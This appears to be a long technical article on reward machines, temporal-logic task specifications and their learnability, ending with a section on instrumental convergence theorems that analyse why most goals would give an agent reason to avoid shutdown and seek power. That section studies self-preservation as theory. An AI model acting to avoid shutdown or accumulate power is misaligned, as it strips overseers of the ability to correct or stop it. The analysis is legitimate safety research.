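Suppose all the estimates start at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the robot walks from the corridor into the office without coffee. The step earns nothing, so the estimate for $u_0$ stays at 0. With coffee, the same step would have earned 1, so QRM raises the estimate for $u_1$ to 0.5. The robot can therefore learn how to deliver coffee before it has found any.

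These counterfactual updates are valid because the machine state doesn't affect how the environment behaves. They would be wrong if, say, carrying coffee slowed the robot down and the environment state didn't include whether it was carrying any. The method also relies on Q-learning being off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy from experience gathered under another.

One experience can also help with several tasks. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a robot that alternates between delivering coffee, patrolling four locations and delivering both coffee and mail. The three machines have 4, 4 and 5 states, so each step updates 13 tables. If the robot passes through the office on patrol, it improves its estimates for the two delivery tasks. The researchers prove that QRM converges to an optimal policy for every task, whereas methods that split a task into separately learned parts can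 converge to a worse policy.

Krug and Neider tested QRM in an office of 15 by 11 cells. The robot had to visit one inner office, then another, and then return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. Every 5,000 steps, they evaluated the current policy over 20 runs of at most 500 steps each. They averaged the last ten evaluations and scaled the result so that 1 was the best possible score. QRM reached 1, while Q-learning that used only the robot's location kept scoring low. In continuous environments, a neural network that received the last 100 states also did poorly, although 100 states should have been enough to cover the task.

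That experiment shows that the machine's memory helps, but not how much the counterfactual updates add, because ordinary Q-learning had neither. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of the updates by comparing two agents trained with the same counting automaton, a reward machine with numerical counters. Only one agent used counterfactual updates. The task was to keep visiting location A until event B appeared, which had a 50% chance of happening after each visit, and then to visit location C as many times as A. The agent with counterfactual updates learned the task, while the other improved only towards the end of training and didn't catch up.

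### What a finite machine cannot store

A reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward, and additional states let it distinguish more kinds of history. Toro Icarte and colleagues state that the reward can depend on the history only through a finite set of regular expressions, which describe patterns in sequences. These patterns can include sequences, loops and conditions, but not unlimited counting.

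For example, suppose a robot borrows cups and earns a reward of 1 at the office if it has returned exactly as many as it took. A machine with ten states can't have a different state for each number of borrowed cups from 0 to 10, so at least two of these numbers must share a state. Suppose three and seven do. If the robot then returns three cups and goes to the office, the machine gives the same reward whether the robot took three or seven, although the robot should earn 1 only if it took three. A designer who knows the maximum number of cups can build a large enough machine, but no finite machine works for every number.

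Varricchione and colleagues extend the reward machine with a stack, a pile of symbols that the machine can change only at the top. In their main example, a robot must find a treasure in a maze and return by the same route. On the way in, the machine adds each move to the top of the stack. On the way back, the robot must reverse the move at the top, and the machine then removes that move from the stack.

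The drawback is that the product process must now include the contents of the stack. With four directions, there are about 1.4 million possible stacks of up to ten moves. But the robot needs only the top symbol to choose its next move back, so Varricchione and colleagues also trained an agent whose policy ignored the rest of the stack. This agent learned the task in 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 mazes, while an agent with access to the whole stack learned it only in the 5 by 5 mazes.

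A counting automaton with two or more counters can in principle do everything a stack can and more, but for the maze it had to encode the whole route as one large number. It succeeded only in the smallest of the three mazes with ordinary Q-learning, and in none of them with counterfactual updates. Varricchione and colleagues attribute the failure with counterfactual updates to the exponential number of counter values that each step would have to update. Counterfactual updates are therefore most useful when the machine has few configurations.

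Some of the agents completed eight deliveries after training on only four. In a task with moving balls, an agent with a stack did better than one with a recurrent neural network, which has to learn what to remember. The comparison favours the stack, though, because the designers had already built the structure of the task into the machine.

### When the labels are wrong

Reward machines depend on a correct labelling function, which somebody usually has to program for each environment. Krug and Neider avoid this by putting conditions on the raw state into the machine itself. Their symbolic reward machine might check whether the robot's $x$ and $y$ coordinates both lie between 5 and 6, instead of checking for the event "office". With the same random seeds, their version of QRM performed exactly as well as the original. This approach suits states that consist of a few meaningful numbers, but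 it would be hard to recognise a coffee cup using conditions on individual pixels.

*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses a language model to write the reward machine and a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, to label the images. Given a task description in ordinary English, the language model produced a machine equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 runs and a malformed one in the other six. Parac and Ardon trained the policies with expert-written machines, so the policies' success rates mainly test the image labels, not the whole process. In one simulated task, a robot arm put a cube in a drawer in 87 percent of trials, compared with at most 6 percent for methods without a reward machine.

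Even rare labelling errors can do a lot of damage because they persist in the machine state. If a detector wrongly reports a broken decoration on 2 percent of steps, the chance of at least one false report over 50 steps is about 64 percent. A single false report puts the coffee task's reward machine in $u_2$ for the rest of the episode.

Parac and Ardon reduce this problem by keeping a probability for each machine state. Suppose the robot is certainly in $u_0$, it breaks a decoration on 2 percent of steps, and the detector catches 90 percent of real breakages. When the detector reports one, the probability that it is real is

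$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.02} \approx 0.48.$$

The agent therefore gives $u_2$ a probability of 48 percent and can revise it as more labels arrive. The policy receives the probabilities of the machine's states as input, and the reward at each step is the change in the expected total of the machine's rewards so far.

Parac and Ardon deliberately flipped 2 percent of the labels in a task where the agent had to visit six objects in a set order of colours. The agent succeeded 79 percent of the time when it used probabilities and 55 percent when it took every label as correct. In a task where the robot arm had to close and lock a drawer and a window, using probabilities raised the success rate from 16 to 53 percent, still far below the 97 percent reached with true labels. The vision model was bad at recognising when the drawer and window were closed. The method also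 requires the detector's error rate, which Parac and Ardon estimated from examples with true labels.

### Learning the machine from traces

An agent that isn't given a reward machine can try to infer one from traces, records of the events and rewards in past episodes. A common approach is to start with a one-state machine and train with it until it predicts a wrong reward. The agent saves that episode as a counterexample. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then finds the smallest machine consistent with all the counterexamples so far, and training restarts with the new machine.

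Consider four traces from the coffee task:

| Events | Rewards |
|---|---|
| office | 0 |
| coffee, office | 0, 1 |
| decoration, office | 0, 0 |
| decoration, coffee, office | 0, 0, 0 |

The first two traces rule out a one-state machine, because "office" earns a different reward in each. With two states, the machine must start in one where the office earns 0 and move to the other when the robot gets coffee. The third trace means that a decoration must leave the machine in the starting state. Getting coffee after that would then lead to a reward at the office, which contradicts the fourth trace, so the machine needs a third state. It doesn't need a fourth if every episode ends on delivery, because no trace shows what happens afterwards.

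Krug and Neider found the same effect. In the discrete office, their algorithm learned a machine with one state fewer than the true one, but it gave the same rewards in every possible episode. In a continuous version, the learned boundaries of a room were off by at most about 0.002, and the resulting policy was good but not optimal. They prove that the algorithm eventually finds an equivalent machine, provided that the agent sees every possible sequence of states infinitely often and that the solver's templates can express the right conditions. Until then, a learned machine may give the correct rewards for every episode so far and still give incorrect ones in the next.

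Noisy rewards can make exact matching impossible. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), which extends a shorter 2022 paper, describes a robot that finds equipment, mines gold or platinum and sells it at a market where prices vary. The same sequence of events might earn 0.95 in one episode and 1 in the next, and no ordinary reward machine can fit both. Even when one does fit the data, it may need many extra states to account for random variation.

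A stochastic reward machine outputs a probability distribution over rewards. The solver accepts a machine if every observed reward is within a known distance of the machine's predicted mean. Learning the means is enough, because two machines with the same means have the same optimal policy. If a new trace is inconsistent with the current machine, the algorithm first tries to adjust the means and looks for a new structure only if that fails.

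Corazza and colleagues ran each method ten times on the mining task and on a farming task. Their algorithm learned an optimal policy in both, while an existing method for ordinary reward machines timed out. They also tried replaying each contradictory episode to average out the noise. This was slower than their algorithm on the mining task, where they used 20 replays, and it made no further progress at some point on the farming task, where the robot couldn't repeat the same episode even five times. All three methods did equally well without noise. The new algorithm needs to know the maximum size of the noise in advance, and the noise must be small enough that rewards with different means can still be told apart.

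These solvers still need labels, or a state simple enough for the machine to test directly. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn the labels and the machine together from raw observations and rewards. A neural network turns each observation into probabilities for a set of symbols, which at first have no meaning. If $\tilde p_j$ is the probability of symbol $j$ and $T_j$ is a matrix of the machine's transition probabilities for that symbol, the probabilities of the machine states change from $\tilde q$ to

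$$\tilde q' = \sum_j \tilde p_j\,(\tilde q\,T_j).$$

Another matrix converts these into a prediction of the reward. Every step is differentiable, so training can adjust the network and both matrices together to reduce the prediction error. A temperature setting pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, which makes the result behave more like an ordinary finite-state machine.

Dewidar and Umili tested the method on navigation tasks, using either the agent's coordinates or 64-by-64-pixel images. Over five runs per task, it generally earned more reward during training than recurrent networks, especially when the agent had to avoid certain items. They attribute this to the immediate penalties for breaking such a rule, which make it easier to learn which observations matter. Allowing 30 machine states instead of 5 made little difference. But they gave the method the correct number of symbols, five,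 which a designer often wouldn't know for a new environment.

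## How are tasks written in temporal logic, and can agents learn them?

A designer who builds a reward machine has to work out its states and transitions. For a task such as "keep patrolling the kitchen and the office, and never enter the gallery", it is often easier to write a formula and let a program build the machine. The usual language for such formulas is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole infinite sequence of events, and the agent aims to maximise the probability that it is true.

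### The four operators

Like a reward machine, an LTL formula relies on propositions, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", and a labelling function. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or", and four operators deal with time:

| Operator | Meaning | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| X $a$ (next) | $a$ is true at the next step | X hall: be in the hall one step from now |
| F $a$ (eventually) | $a$ is true now or at some later step | F office: reach the office |
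| G $a$ (always) | $a$ is true now and at every later step | G ¬decoration: never break a decoration |
| $a$ U $b$ (until) | $b$ is true at some step, and $a$ is true at every step before it | ¬office U coffee: stay out of the office until you have coffee |

Designers can nest the operators. The coffee task becomes ¬decoration U (coffee ∧ (¬decoration U office)), which means the robot gets coffee and then reaches the office without breaking anything on the way. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses three standard control problems in temporal logic. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, driving a car to the top of a hill is F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is F G up. The order of the operators matters, because G F up would let the pendulum fall as long as it always came up again.

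A formula ranks histories into only two grades, those that satisfy it and those that don't. Its propositions, like a reward machine's labels, can depend on actions as well as states. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a general agent using goals whose propositions depend on both.

### What a finite history can settle

LTL formulas differ in whether a finite history can settle them. If a formula is co-safe, every success is certain after finitely many steps. A robot with the task F office has succeeded once it reaches the office, and nothing it does afterwards can change that. This is relevant to whether such tasks give an agent a reason to gather resources. With a safety formula, it is every failure that becomes certain after finitely many steps. A robot that breaks a decoration has permanently violated G ¬decoration, but no finite period of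 good behaviour proves that it will never break one.

Recurrence formulas require something to happen infinitely often. For example, G F kitchen means "keep coming back to the kitchen". No finite history can determine whether this formula holds, because a robot that has visited the kitchen a thousand times may never return, and one that has never been there may start visiting it repeatedly.

A formula is finitary if a fixed number of steps always settles it. An example is hall ∧ X hall, "be in the hall now and at the next step". The coffee formula is co-safe but not finitary, because a robot that wanders the corridor forever fails even though it could still have succeeded at every step.

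A variant called LTLf applies the same operators to finite sequences. "Always" then means at every step until the end, and "eventually" means by the end. This changes the meaning of some formulas considerably. For example, G F kitchen is true of a finite sequence exactly when the robot is in the kitchen at the last step, because at that step "eventually" can only refer to the present.

Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, use LTLf and the more expressive LDLf to specify rewards. The designer pairs each formula with a number, and the agent receives that number whenever its history so far satisfies the formula. For example, a designer could reward a robot for serving coffee only if someone has asked for it. Each formula translates into an ordinary finite automaton, and combining the automata with the environment gives an equivalent MDP.

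### From a formula to a policy

Infinite sequences require a different kind of automaton, such as a Büchi automaton, which has finitely many states and some transitions marked as accepting. To accept an infinite sequence, the automaton must be able to take accepting transitions infinitely often as it reads the sequence. (Some versions mark states instead.) Büchi automata can express every property that LTL can express, along with some others. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses them to specify tasks that never end.

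The patrol task G F kitchen ∧ G F office can be written as an automaton with two states, one for "kitchen next" and one for "office next". Reaching the kitchen moves the automaton from the first state to the second, and reaching the office moves it back. The move back is the accepting transition, so each accepting transition completes a round.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps that most methods share. A program translates the formula into an automaton and forms the product process of the automaton and the environment. It then attaches rewards to the product, typically 1 for each accepting transition, and runs a standard algorithm such as Q-learning.

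Some formulas require a guess. For F G hall, "eventually stay in the hall for good", the automaton must pick a step from which to check that the robot never leaves the hall, and no past event shows which step to pick. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses limit-deterministic automata, which allow such guesses only before the first accepting transition. The agent makes the guess by taking an extra action that changes the automaton's state without moving the robot. If the robot later leaves the hall, the automaton enters a state from which it can never accept.

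### Rewards that favour the wrong policy

Maximising the reward is not always the same as maximising the probability of satisfying the formula. Suppose a robot must eventually reach an office upstairs. The stairs take one step, but the robot falls and breaks down 20 percent of the time. The lift is safe but unreliable, and at each step it works with probability $q$. The robot chooses once and can't change its mind. If arrival earns 1 and ends the episode, the stairs are worth 0.8 and the lift is worth

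$$V = q + (1-q)\gamma V = \frac{q}{1-\gamma(1-q)}.$$

| Choice | Chance of ever arriving | Value at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Value at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lift, $q = 0.1$ | 1 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Lift, $q = 0.001$ | 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The lift is always the better choice for the formula "F office". With discounted rewards and $q = 0.1$, the stairs are better at a discount factor of 0.9 and the lift is better at 0.99. With $q = 0.001$, the discount factor would have to exceed about 0.9997 for the lift to be better. A designer who doesn't know $q$ can't tell whether a given discount factor is high enough.

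For recurrence tasks, even a discount factor close to 1 may not make the policy with the highest expected reward the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Hahn and colleagues compare two policies. The first is certain to make an accepting transition every ten steps. The second has a 0.5 probability of making one at every step, and otherwise never makes any. The first is better because it is certain to satisfy the formula. But if each accepting transition earns 1, the first policy's value is at most $0.1/(1-\gamma)$ and the second's is $0.5/(1-\gamma)$, so the second has the higher value at every discount factor.

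### Counting acceptances instead of steps

Hahn and colleagues fix this by turning the task into one of reaching a target. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) describes a method that makes every accepting transition in the product process lead to an added target state with probability $1-\zeta$ and multiplies the probabilities of its other destinations by $\zeta$. The agent then maximises its chance of reaching the target. A run with $n$ accepting transitions reaches it with probability $1-\zeta^n$, and a run with infinitely many reaches it with certainty, however far apart they are. The certain policy in the example above now scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.5.

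The method can still go wrong if $\zeta$ is too low. Suppose one robot always completes 100 patrols and then breaks down, while another patrols forever with probability 0.5 and otherwise never completes a round. At $\zeta = 0.99$, the first robot reaches the target 63 percent of the time and the second 50 percent, so the first ranks higher although it never satisfies the formula. At $\zeta = 0.999$, the first robot's chance falls to 10 percent and the second correctly ranks higher. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) proves that every environment has a threshold above which the best policy for the modified problem is also best for the formula. As Alur and colleagues point out, the threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. In practice, designers choose a high value without knowing whether it is above the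 threshold.

Eventual discounting does much the same thing with rewards. It applies the discount factor only when the agent visits an accepting state. Over a run with $n$ visits, the agent earns $1+\gamma+\cdots+\gamma^{n-1} = (1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$. This is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the chance of reaching Hahn and colleagues' target when $\zeta = \gamma$.

Both repairs make the agent indifferent to delay. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, note that eventual discounting gives the same return to every policy that eventually reaches a goal, however long it takes. They therefore discount every step and accept that the resulting policy may not have the highest probability of satisfying the formula. That seems reasonable for most robots, since few people would want one to wait a thousand steps for a lift, but it means the objective is no longer the LTL formula.

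Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) change the logic itself in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*. In geometric LTL (GLTL), each temporal operator has a constant probability of expiring at each step, so "eventually" means "before the operator expires". Suppose it expires with probability 0.01 after each step on which the robot hasn't arrived. The chance that the lift arrives in time then equals its discounted value at $\gamma = 0.99$, which is 0.92 for the faster lift and 0.09 for the slower one. "Always" becomes more lenient. A robot with a 0.1 percent chance of breaking a decoration at each step will certainly break one in the end, so it satisfies the LTL formula with probability 0, but it satisfies the GLTL version with probability about 0.91. Littman and colleagues designed GLTL so that an agent could learn approximately correct behaviour in finite time.

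### Limits on translating formulas into rewards

Alur and colleagues ask whether a designer who knows the states and actions, but not the transition probabilities, can always find a reward whose best policies are also best for the formula. For discounted rewards, the answer is no, even for a formula as simple as F office.

The stairs and the lift illustrate their proof. Suppose some discounted reward ranked the two options correctly whatever the probabilities. If the stairs always worked and the lift never did, the stairs would have to earn a higher return by some margin. Now suppose the lift works on one step in a billion and the stairs fail very occasionally. The lift is now the better choice, because it is certain to arrive eventually. But nearly all of a discounted return comes from the early steps, when the lift almost certainly hasn't moved, so the lift's return barely changes and the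 stairs still earn more. The argument also covers rewards that depend on the whole history, so extra memory doesn't help. A similar argument works for safety formulas.

Using the long-run average reward avoids this problem for F office. A reward machine can give 1 at every step after arrival, so the lift averages 1 and the stairs average 0.8. The long-run average doesn't work for G F kitchen. Any suitable machine would have to give a higher average reward for constant visits than for none. But a robot that visits once every million steps gets nearly the same average as one that never visits, so a 99 percent chance of constant visits would score higher than a certainty of rare ones, even though rare visits also satisfy the task. This result applies to a single machine that reads only the labels and has to work in every environment. In 2021, Alur and colleagues left open whether a designer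 could build a suitable machine for each set of states and actions.

The repairs in the last section are consistent with these theorems, because each has a parameter that must be set close enough to 1 for the particular environment. Alur and colleagues also attribute part of the difficulty to the formulas themselves. A robot standing on a floor that never collapses satisfies "always stay safe" with probability 1, but if the floor has a one-in-a-billion chance of collapsing at each step, that probability falls to 0. A tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can therefore turn the best policy into the worst, but would hardly change a discounted return.

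### A transition too rare to see

The standard requirement is that a learner's policy be "probably approximately correct" (PAC). This means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's chance of satisfying the formula is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The guarantee must hold in every environment, and the number of samples may grow only polynomially with $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula has a learning algorithm with this guarantee if and only if the formula is finitary. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no such algorithm exists for safety formulas as a class.

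The theorem therefore excludes even F kitchen. To see why, suppose a robot is in a hall with two levers. When pulled, one lever opens the kitchen door with probability $p$, and the other drops the robot into a cellar with no exit, also with probability $p$. Otherwise nothing happens. In a second building the levers are swapped, and the robot doesn't know which building it is in. With probability 1, the robot eventually gets into the kitchen if it always pulls the lever that opens the door, and ends up in the cellar if it always pulls the other.

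One informative pull is enough to identify the right lever. But the chance that $N$ pulls all do nothing is $(1-p)^N$, and in that case the robot's experience is equally likely in both buildings. Whatever rule it uses to choose, it will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. To keep the risk of failure at or below $\delta$, it needs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N \leq \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

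For $\delta = 0.1$, that is about 1,600 pulls if $p$ is one in a thousand, 1.6 million if it is one in a million, and 1.6 billion if it is one in a billion. Any number of pulls the designer fixes in advance is too small for some $p$. This is true even if the robot can return to the start any number of times, or has a simulator that lets it try any action in any state.

With discounting, the same mistake barely matters. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p$ is one in a million, the right lever is worth about 0.0001 and the wrong one 0, so either choice is approximately correct. Under an LTL formula, a rare transition still matters because the agent has infinitely many chances to trigger it. Yang and colleagues extend the proof to every non-finitary formula. They label the rooms in such buildings so that the formula's truth depends on where the robot ends up.

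They also ran several existing algorithms on the two-lever problem, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. The number of samples needed for a 90 percent chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell. But the theorem concerns the worst-case environment and doesn't imply that learning fails in ordinary ones.

There are three ways around the theorem, each relaxing one of its conditions. First, if the designer knows that no possible transition has a probability below one in a thousand, 1,609 pulls are enough in the lever example. Second, an algorithm can report a bound on how far from optimal its policy might be, although Yang and colleagues note that this bound can be as high as 1, which is uninformative. Third, the designer can change the task. If every episode ends within 100 steps, as in many uses of LTLf, the first 100 steps determine whether any formula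 is satisfied, so the task is finitary.

### Agents that accept new formulas

The methods so far train a separate policy for each formula. Jackermeier and Abate's DeepLTL trains a single policy that can follow formulas it has never seen. During training, the agent receives random sequences of things to reach and avoid, such as "reach blue while avoiding green, then reach yellow". It earns a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid. The sequences become longer and harder as the agent improves.

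When the agent receives a new formula, a program translates it into a Büchi automaton and searches for paths that lead to an accepting state and can return to it forever. Each path becomes a sequence of things to reach and avoid. The agent uses its value estimates to choose a sequence, and chooses again whenever the automaton changes state. An endless path has to be cut off after a fixed number of repetitions.

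Looking at whole sequences helps the agent plan ahead. If the task is to visit a blue region and then a green one, an agent that handles one subtask at a time will go to the nearest blue region, even if another blue region is much closer to a green one. When two destinations are acceptable, DeepLTL can also choose the one with the safer route.

Jackermeier and Abate tested 16 complex formulas in three simulated environments: LetterWorld, a 7 by 7 grid of letters; ZoneEnv, where a robot moves continuously between coloured regions; and FlatWorld, where regions can overlap. They compared DeepLTL with two earlier systems. LTL2Action uses a neural network to read the formula itself, and GCRL-LTL combines policies for separate subtasks. Each system trained for 15 million steps per environment. The average success rates were:

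| Environment | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld (5 formulas) | 62% | 94% | 99% |
| ZoneEnv (6 formulas) | 62% | 87% | 93% |
| FlatWorld (5 formulas) | 59% | 58% | 97% |

DeepLTL had the highest or joint highest success rate on every formula. It also needed the fewest steps in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, though not on every FlatWorld task. On six recurrence tasks, it completed 1.3 to 2.6 times as many rounds per episode as GCRL-LTL. Counting rounds is a sensible measure, but no finite episode can show that an agent satisfies a recurrence formula.

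The formulas were new to the agent but used familiar letters and regions. The policy network also doesn't have to remember which parts of the task are complete, because the automaton tracks them and supplies the remaining sequence. An agent like this can satisfy a formula about whole histories even though its network acts only on the current state and a list of what to do next.

Success on these formulas does not guarantee success on much longer ones. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if a deterministic policy uses only the current state and the goal, and is not optimal, then its failure rate relative to the best possible policy has no upper bound below 100 percent across goals of all lengths.

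## How does the case for convergent subgoals depend on what goals range over?

Reward machines and temporal logic let a designer reward states, sequences of events or the agent's own actions. An agent's goal can also range over any of these, and which one it ranges over affects whether most goals would give the agent a reason to stay switched on. The best-known theorems about instrumental convergence compare how many goals favour each of the agent's options, and the result depends on which outcomes can differ in value under those goals.

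### Swapping the outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the argument with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, and he can finish with either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. A goal gives each of these three endings a utility. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them:

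| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

These six goals form an orbit, the set of all goals produced by permuting which outcomes receive which values. Two favour going left and four favour going right.

The pattern holds whatever the numbers are. If a goal ranks death highest, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry gives a goal that ranks the cherry highest, and swapping those of death and the apple gives one that ranks the apple highest. Each goal that favours death therefore corresponds to two goals that favour survival, and no two goals that favour death correspond to the same one.

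In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved results of this kind for Markov decision processes with rewards on states. Suppose two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can't reach any other way. The larger region contains a copy of the smaller one if swapping pairs of states turns everything the agent could do in the smaller region into something it could do in the larger. When it does, applying the same swap to a reward function that makes the smaller region strictly better produces one that makes the larger region strictly better. So in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour the larger region as favour the smaller.

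More states alone are not enough. If chance affects the transitions irregularly, a large region may not contain a copy of a small one. The agent also has to look ahead. With a discount factor of 0, only the reward for the next state matters, so two actions that each lead to a single new state are equally likely to be best, whatever states can be reached afterward.

The symmetry can be less exact for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, because only the states they end up in affect the average. Turner and colleagues prove that if such an agent can reach at least three states in which it could stay forever, then for any one of those states, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. A robot with no reason to settle in the centre of a room may still pass through it, but it can't leave shutdown, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown altogether.

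They connect this to a definition of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the best return available from state $s$ under the reward function $R$. The power of the state is an average over possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E_R\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr].$$

The formula leaves out the reward for $s$ itself, which the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose the reward for each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

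An option that gives an agent more power isn't always the best choice for most goals, because power is an average of the value attainable across goals, while the theorems are about for how many goals an option is best. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which visiting the most powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

Computer chess is a practical example of the counting argument. An engine that scores positions at random still plays better the further ahead it searches. A branch with more positions is more likely to contain the highest score, so the engine tends to choose moves that give its pieces more mobility, which also helps it win.

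### Agents that do not optimise

The 2019 theorems are about optimal policies, which trained agents rarely have. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. It applies to any decision procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of each outcome. The procedure is $n$-fold retargetable from a set of outcomes $A$ to a set $B$ if each parameter that favours $A$ has $n$ permuted versions that favour $B$, and different parameters never share a version. Every orbit then contains at least $n$ times as many parameters that favour $B$ as favour $A$. Excluding ties, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the parameters in each orbit favour $B$, or 2/3 in the Pac-Man example.

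This condition also covers some agents that don't maximize utility. An agent that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility avoids the ghost for most utility assignments, and one that picks an outcome at random avoids it two-thirds of the time. But a program that always goes left isn't retargetable, because changing the utilities has no effect on it.

Their longer example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player starts in a room full of traps and can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose every first action except climbing down leads to death. If the agent takes the first action with the highest reward, it chooses one of the other four actions at least four times as often as climbing down in every orbit, so it dies under most reward functions.

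If we keep the game the same but change the domain of the reward, so that it depends on the screen after 1,000 steps, most reward functions favour climbing down, because a living player can reach far more screens. The same count predicts that an agent with this kind of goal will leave the first room. The value of $n$ is the number of screens the player can reach only by leaving that room divided by the number it can reach without leaving, rounded down.

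Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes, but also less useful. They expect better training methods to be more retargetable over outcomes. DQN, an early deep-learning version of Q-learning, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the rewards they consider. A method that explores the whole level can learn to go wherever the reward is. The parameter here is the training reward, and they describe the step from different training rewards to different learned goals as speculation.

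### Final states, observations and actions

Turner has also compared the main goal domains within a single environment. An agent looks at a black-and-white image of two by two pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and its later actions no longer affect what it sees. If it flips the second pixel instead, it stays in control. The number of possible outcomes after each choice depends on what the goal ranks:

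| What the goal ranks | Outcomes if alive | Outcomes if dead | Share of goals that favour staying alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation histories | $4^{49}$, about $3 \times 10^{29}$ | 1 | all but about 1 in $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Final images | 8 | 1 | 8/9 |
| Action-observation histories | $4^{49}$ | $4^{49}$ | 1/2 |

Turner describes the case for instrumental convergence as strong for goals over observation histories, moderate for rewards on states and non-existent for goals over action-observation histories. His figure for final images is 16/17, because he counts all 16 possible images. But the agent must flip exactly one pixel at every step, so only half of those images can appear at the final step.

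Rewards on states favour staying alive less strongly than goals over observation histories do, because they can distinguish fewer outcomes. In Turner's version, the final image lasts forever, so it is all that matters to an agent that maximises its average reward. An unrestricted goal over observation histories can also favour one order of images over others that end with the same image. Staying alive lets an agent control the order as well as the final image, so the extra distinctions all count in favour of survival.

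A goal over action-observation histories can distinguish as many histories after death as after survival, because it can rank sequences of actions that no longer do anything. Swapping the two sets of histories turns any goal that makes staying alive strictly better into one that makes dying strictly better. Goals of this kind can reward any behaviour, and Turner says that the best behaviour for a typical one would look like random twitching.

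### Three steps and an off switch

A smaller example, derived here from the definitions above rather than taken from Turner's work, shows where the difference comes from. At the first step, a robot either shuts down or stays on. At each of the next two steps, it chooses between beeping and silence. The robot observes its last action while it is on. Once it is off, it observes nothing and its choices have no effect.

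Suppose every outcome is equally likely to be the best one. The chance that the robot should stay on is then the number of outcomes available to it while on, divided by the total number of outcomes:

| What the goal ranks | Outcomes if on | Outcomes if off | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final observation | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Observation history | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Action-observation history | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

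The last row includes the choices that the robot makes while off, even though they have no effect. If a robot that has shut down makes no choices, there is only one history in which it is off, and the chance returns to 4/5. This seems the more natural description of a machine without power. The last row's assumption would suit a robot whose computer keeps running after somebody disconnects its speaker and motors.

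A designer can turn a goal over histories into a goal over final states by adding memory to the state, like the kitchen flag. Whether this restores the reason to stay on depends on what the memory records:

| Memory added to the final observation | Final states if on | Final states if off | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Middle action, recorded only while on | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
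| Middle action, recorded on or off | 4 | 2 | 4/6 |
| Both later actions, recorded on or off | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

A robot that is on can already see its last action, so remembering the middle action as well gives it four possible final states. If the memory stops working at shutdown, it strengthens the case for staying on. If the memory keeps recording, the robot can also choose between different final states while off, which reduces the advantage of staying on.

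More generally, suppose there are $k$ later steps with $m$ actions each. The robot can reach $m^k$ different final states if it stays on, and the memory records $j$ of its ineffective actions if it doesn't. The chance that staying on is best is

$$\frac{m^k}{m^k + m^j} = \frac{1}{1 + m^{-(k-j)}}.$$

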